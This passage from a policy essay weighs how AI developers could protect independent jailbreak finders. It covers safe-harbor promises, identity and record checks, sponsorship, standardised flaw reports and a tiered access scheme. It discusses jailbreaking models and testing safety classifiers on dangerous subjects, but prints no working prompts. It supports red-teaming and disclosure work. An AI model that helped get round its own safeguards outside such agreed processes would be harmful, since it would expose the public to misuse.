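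The Portuguese exemption covers acts that would otherwise be illegal access or interception. Most jailbreak finders log in with a valid account, so they face little of this legal risk to begin with, and the exemption doesn't stop a developer from closing their accounts.

A company's own promise can cover more. HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party makes a claim. HackerOne's guidance includes "safety bypasses" in the protected work, which should cover jailbreaks. HackerOne also tells companies not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. Anthropic's present policy does not follow the first recommendation,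 because Anthropic reserves that decision for itself.

It is hard to tell how many finders this promise protects. HackerOne includes its older safe harbor for ordinary security research in every new programme, but companies have to opt in to the AI version, and those that do get a badge on their HackerOne page. In its announcement, HackerOne listed Anthropic as a customer but named no company that had adopted the AI version.

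The promise also covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model. A finder who jailbreaks the chatbot is protected from action by the bank, but may have broken the terms of the model's developer, which hasn't made the same promise.

### Checking a person's identity

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept individuals for cybersecurity work, on proof of who they are, but give them less than they give organisations.

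Individuals can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Applicants need a paid plan and must register at least two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key, before they can verify their identity. The company Persona handles verification, which includes a check of government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI may still reject applicants who complete these steps.

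Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open to independent researchers, volunteer maintainers of open-source software and bug bounty hunters on any paid plan. Anthropic asks these applicants for a government photo ID, a description of their security work and sometimes a live selfie. It aims to answer them within two days, compared with two weeks for an organisation's red team.

| | Open to individuals | Organisations only |
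|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue: fewer refusals on some models for defensive work, such as malware analysis | Daybreak Red: penetration testing, exploit development, specialised cyber models |
| Anthropic | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Red Team Access for up to 75 people; Specialized Access for up to 25, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |

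Individuals can get more access than they could at the start of 2026. Anthropic first limited Mythos to selected companies, but its lowest tier now includes later Mythos models, so a bug bounty hunter with a passport can apply to use them. OpenAI is more cautious with its newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for everyone on Daybreak Blue, although OpenAI says a few individuals have Red access as an exception.

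Neither programme permits jailbreaking. Anthropic adjusts only its cyber safeguards, and its *Usage Policy* still applies, so a verified user who tricks Claude into answering a question about pathogens breaks the same rule as anyone else. But the programmes weaken the claim that a developer needs an employer to vouch for people. If Anthropic can check an independent researcher in two days before loosening a safeguard, it could run the same check before promising not to act against a jailbreak finder's account.

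Identity checks also exclude some people. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. If verification fails, its support staff can't override the result or say which check was responsible. OpenAI also once removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of success.

A pseudonymous finder can show a passport to Persona and go on posting under a pseudonym. That would satisfy someone who mainly wants to keep their hobby from their boss, but not someone who fears the developer, since a company that knows a finder's name can sue more easily. Asking for ID makes sense only if the company first promises not to use it to sue the finder.

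A passport check can't show whether an applicant plans abuse, and a criminal group can pay someone with a clean record to apply. But the check does let a developer ban the person rather than just an account, so someone who is banned can't return the next day with a new e-mail address.

### Counting past findings

A developer could also judge applicants by what they have already found, without learning their names. An applicant would name their account on a bug bounty platform or contest leaderboard and prove they control it, perhaps by posting a code the developer sent them. The developer would know, for example, that the applicant had privately reported 30 jailbreaks over two years.

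Anthropic uses records in this way, but ties them to a legal identity. It accepts a recent credit for finding a catalogued software flaw as proof that a testing firm is genuine, and asks applicants to check that links to their bug bounty profiles work. It also wants the name on the evidence to match the person or organisation it is verifying. Years of findings under a pseudonym would count for little unless something public connected them to the applicant's real name.

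Records may also favour people with an employer. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reviewed the first people Anthropic approved and suggested that the company was responding to public work "tied to a specific organization", such as published write-ups, conference talks or a security firm with customers. This is one newsletter's impression from the early months, when the programme had only one level.

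A rule based on past findings puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Most of the accounts that Shen and colleagues found sharing jailbreaks shared only one, so their owners would have had no record when they shared it. Finders with a good record may also be unable to show it, because private bounties usually forbid them to disclose their results.

Requiring past jailbreaks as a condition of permission to jailbreak is also awkward, since many applicants could only have built their record by breaking a company's terms of service. Applicants could avoid this by building a record in contests or on models they run on their own computers.

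People could cheat by buying an established account or by submitting variations on someone else's technique. Counting separate techniques instead of prompts would make the total harder to inflate. Past honesty doesn't guarantee future honesty, as the extortionist with the bug bounties shows. Still, someone with five years of findings under a pseudonym would have to start again if a developer banned it, which gives them a reason to behave that someone with a week-old account doesn't have.

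### Finding a sponsor

Finders with no employer could ask an organisation to vouch for them. Under the delegation plan of Longpre and colleagues, a nonprofit could do this by letting them use its own API keys, and the developer would deal with the nonprofit if anything went wrong. The sponsoring organisation would need to know each person's name but might not have to share it with the developer.

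Finders could also set up their own organisation. Anthropic lets a small testing firm apply for Red Team Access if it registered as a business at least a year ago, publishes information about its services, has two testers with recognised certificates, and can show a recent client reference or an edited report. The firm must also run background checks and control the devices its testers use. Two certified hobbyists who started a company a year ago and found a client could qualify, even though Anthropic would turn them down as individuals. Pliny's group, BT6, has 28 hackers, well under the limit of 75 users, but they would have to be willing to register and pass the checks.

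A loose online collective would have more trouble. In October 2026, Anthropic said it might refuse an organisation if it couldn't confirm the organisation's identity, or if somebody might compel the organisation to hand over access. A group whose members live in several countries and don't know each other's names could be refused for both reasons.

Whether sponsorship can replace affiliation largely depends on what happens to a sponsor when one of its members misuses the model. Suppose a group has 28 members, each with a 1% chance of misuse in a given year. The chance of at least one incident that year is 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%. If the whole group loses access after a single incident, the sponsor will accept only people it can supervise closely, mostly its own employees, which in effect restores the affiliation requirement. If incidents have no consequences for the sponsor, it might sell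 letters of support to strangers. A developer could instead suspend the member's key after a first incident, and question the sponsor's judgement only if incidents become frequent.

### Making the report speak for itself

People sometimes treat affiliation as a sign of credibility, as they partly did with Amazon's report on Fable 5. A hobbyist without an affiliation can instead establish credibility with a report that other people can check.

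*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the finder names the system, gives the times of the tests, explains the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the finder should also report how often the bad answer appears.

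That frequency matters because models don't answer the same way every time. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds once in 20 attempts, and a developer's staff try it five times. There is a 77% chance that it will fail every time (0.95⁵), and the staff may conclude that the finder made it up. If the form gives the success rate, they know to keep trying.

Finders would send the form to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to every developer or other company that the flaw affects. Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones, yet researchers tend to report it to only one company or to nobody. They also want developers to accept anonymous reports and let the finder discuss the flaw while staff reproduce and fix it. An ordinary company e-mail address does not support these exchanges well. CERT/CC already does some of this work, as it did for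 Dave Kuszmar.

The form would exclude few people other than those who prefer posting a screenshot to counting how often a jailbreak works. The centre would be more open to abuse, because anyone could flood it with reports written by a language model. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, and sending each one to ten companies would add ten places from which it could leak before it is fixed.

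Better reporting gives a company the record it needs to judge conduct afterwards, because a dated report shows what someone found and whom they told, regardless of how they describe themselves. It doesn't protect people during testing, when their accounts are most at risk.

### A scheme with tiers

These conditions work best in combination, with stricter ones where a finder could do more damage.

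| What the finder wants to do | Check in advance | What the finder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Test the safeguards of a released model on ordinary forbidden subjects | None | No lawsuit; no lasting suspension |
| Test the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons | Any one of identity, record, sponsor or employer | The same, within an agreed plan |
| Use a model with reduced safeguards | Identity or a sponsor, plus security controls; organisations only for the strongest versions | Access, which the company continues to monitor |

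Having an employer is still one of several ways to pass a check here. In the first row, the developer doesn't ask about employment because protection there adds little to what an attacker can already do, as long as the developer keeps monitoring the accounts.

The difficult part of the first row is keeping the account open. Suppose Mara finds a jailbreak on Monday, reports it the same day, and gets a receipt. Three weeks later, the company's monitoring flags her prompts and pauses her account. She sends the receipt, and an employee compares her prompts with her report and restores the account. She loses a day or two of access, which is annoying but much better than an unexplained ban.

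If protection depended on reporting jailbreaks, an attacker could report a weak one and keep a strong one secret. If both are in the account's history, the company will see that the report left one out and can close the account. If the attacker tested the strong one with a stolen key, the company may miss it, but the reporting rule didn't help the attacker do that, because the stolen account had no protection. A person who reports only after the company pauses their account is harder to judge. The company could automatically restore accounts whose owners reported before the pause and review later reports by hand.

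A company that receives thousands of reports a month may be slow to decide cases like these. Longpre and colleagues wanted independent third parties to help, which would also stop a company from taking longest over reports from its critics.

The boundary around dangerous subjects also means that a person who develops a technique on mild requests often can't tell whether it would unlock advice about pathogens. Under this scheme, they would report the technique without trying it on dangerous requests, and the developer would run that test itself. That doesn't work for classifiers that react only to dangerous subjects, because nobody can probe them with mild requests. One option is for the company to choose the questions and watch the answers, as Anthropic did in a public demonstration of its classifiers with set questions about chemical weapons. Strangers can then test a dangerous subject without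 being vetted.

The draft Platform Accountability and Transparency Act is a precedent for treating protection and access separately. It would have required social media companies to share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved, and it contained a nearly verbatim copy of Abdo and colleagues' safe harbor, which was open to anyone. A version of the bill in the U.S. Congress has one section for "qualified researchers" and another for the research safe harbor.

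### The finder who publishes at once

Suppose Theo, who posts his universal jailbreak without telling the developer, is pseudonymous and very good at finding jailbreaks. He could easily pass a test of past findings, and he might pass an identity check if he were willing to take one. But he would break the reporting condition that makes the open tier safe to offer.

Theo comes closest to qualifying under the oldest proposal, by Abdo and colleagues, which requires a project to inform the public but doesn't require private notice to the company. That is reasonable for research on social media, where publishing a study of discriminatory advertising doesn't help anyone discriminate. But publishing a jailbreak both informs the public and gives attackers a tool.

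An affiliation requirement wouldn't solve this. Theo would meet it if he were a lecturer, but he could post the jailbreak that evening whether or not he met it.

The developer could ask less of Theo. Anthropic accepts that researchers have a right to publish ordinary software flaws and writes, "We ask only to coordinate on the timing", according to CyberScoop. If Anthropic applied those terms to jailbreaks instead of its bounty's stricter ones, Theo could announce his success on the first day without revealing his method, then publish once the repair was ready. That might be enough for someone who wants credit.

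For someone who insists on posting the method immediately, the company could offer protection from lawsuits without protection from account suspension. It could promise not to sue if he sends it a report when he posts and avoids the most dangerous subjects. This would be more generous than he deserves if his only alternative were to report privately, but he might instead share the jailbreak quietly with friends, like the Discord users who kept their prompts off public platforms, and that can be worse for the developer than a public post.

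Notifying the developer at the moment of posting should not be enough for a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, because someone could copy it within a few hours. For most other jailbreaks, such notice is a small request that even a finder who wants guardrails abolished could accept, since it doesn't delay publication. However, a developer that already follows Pliny on X would gain only a better-written report.
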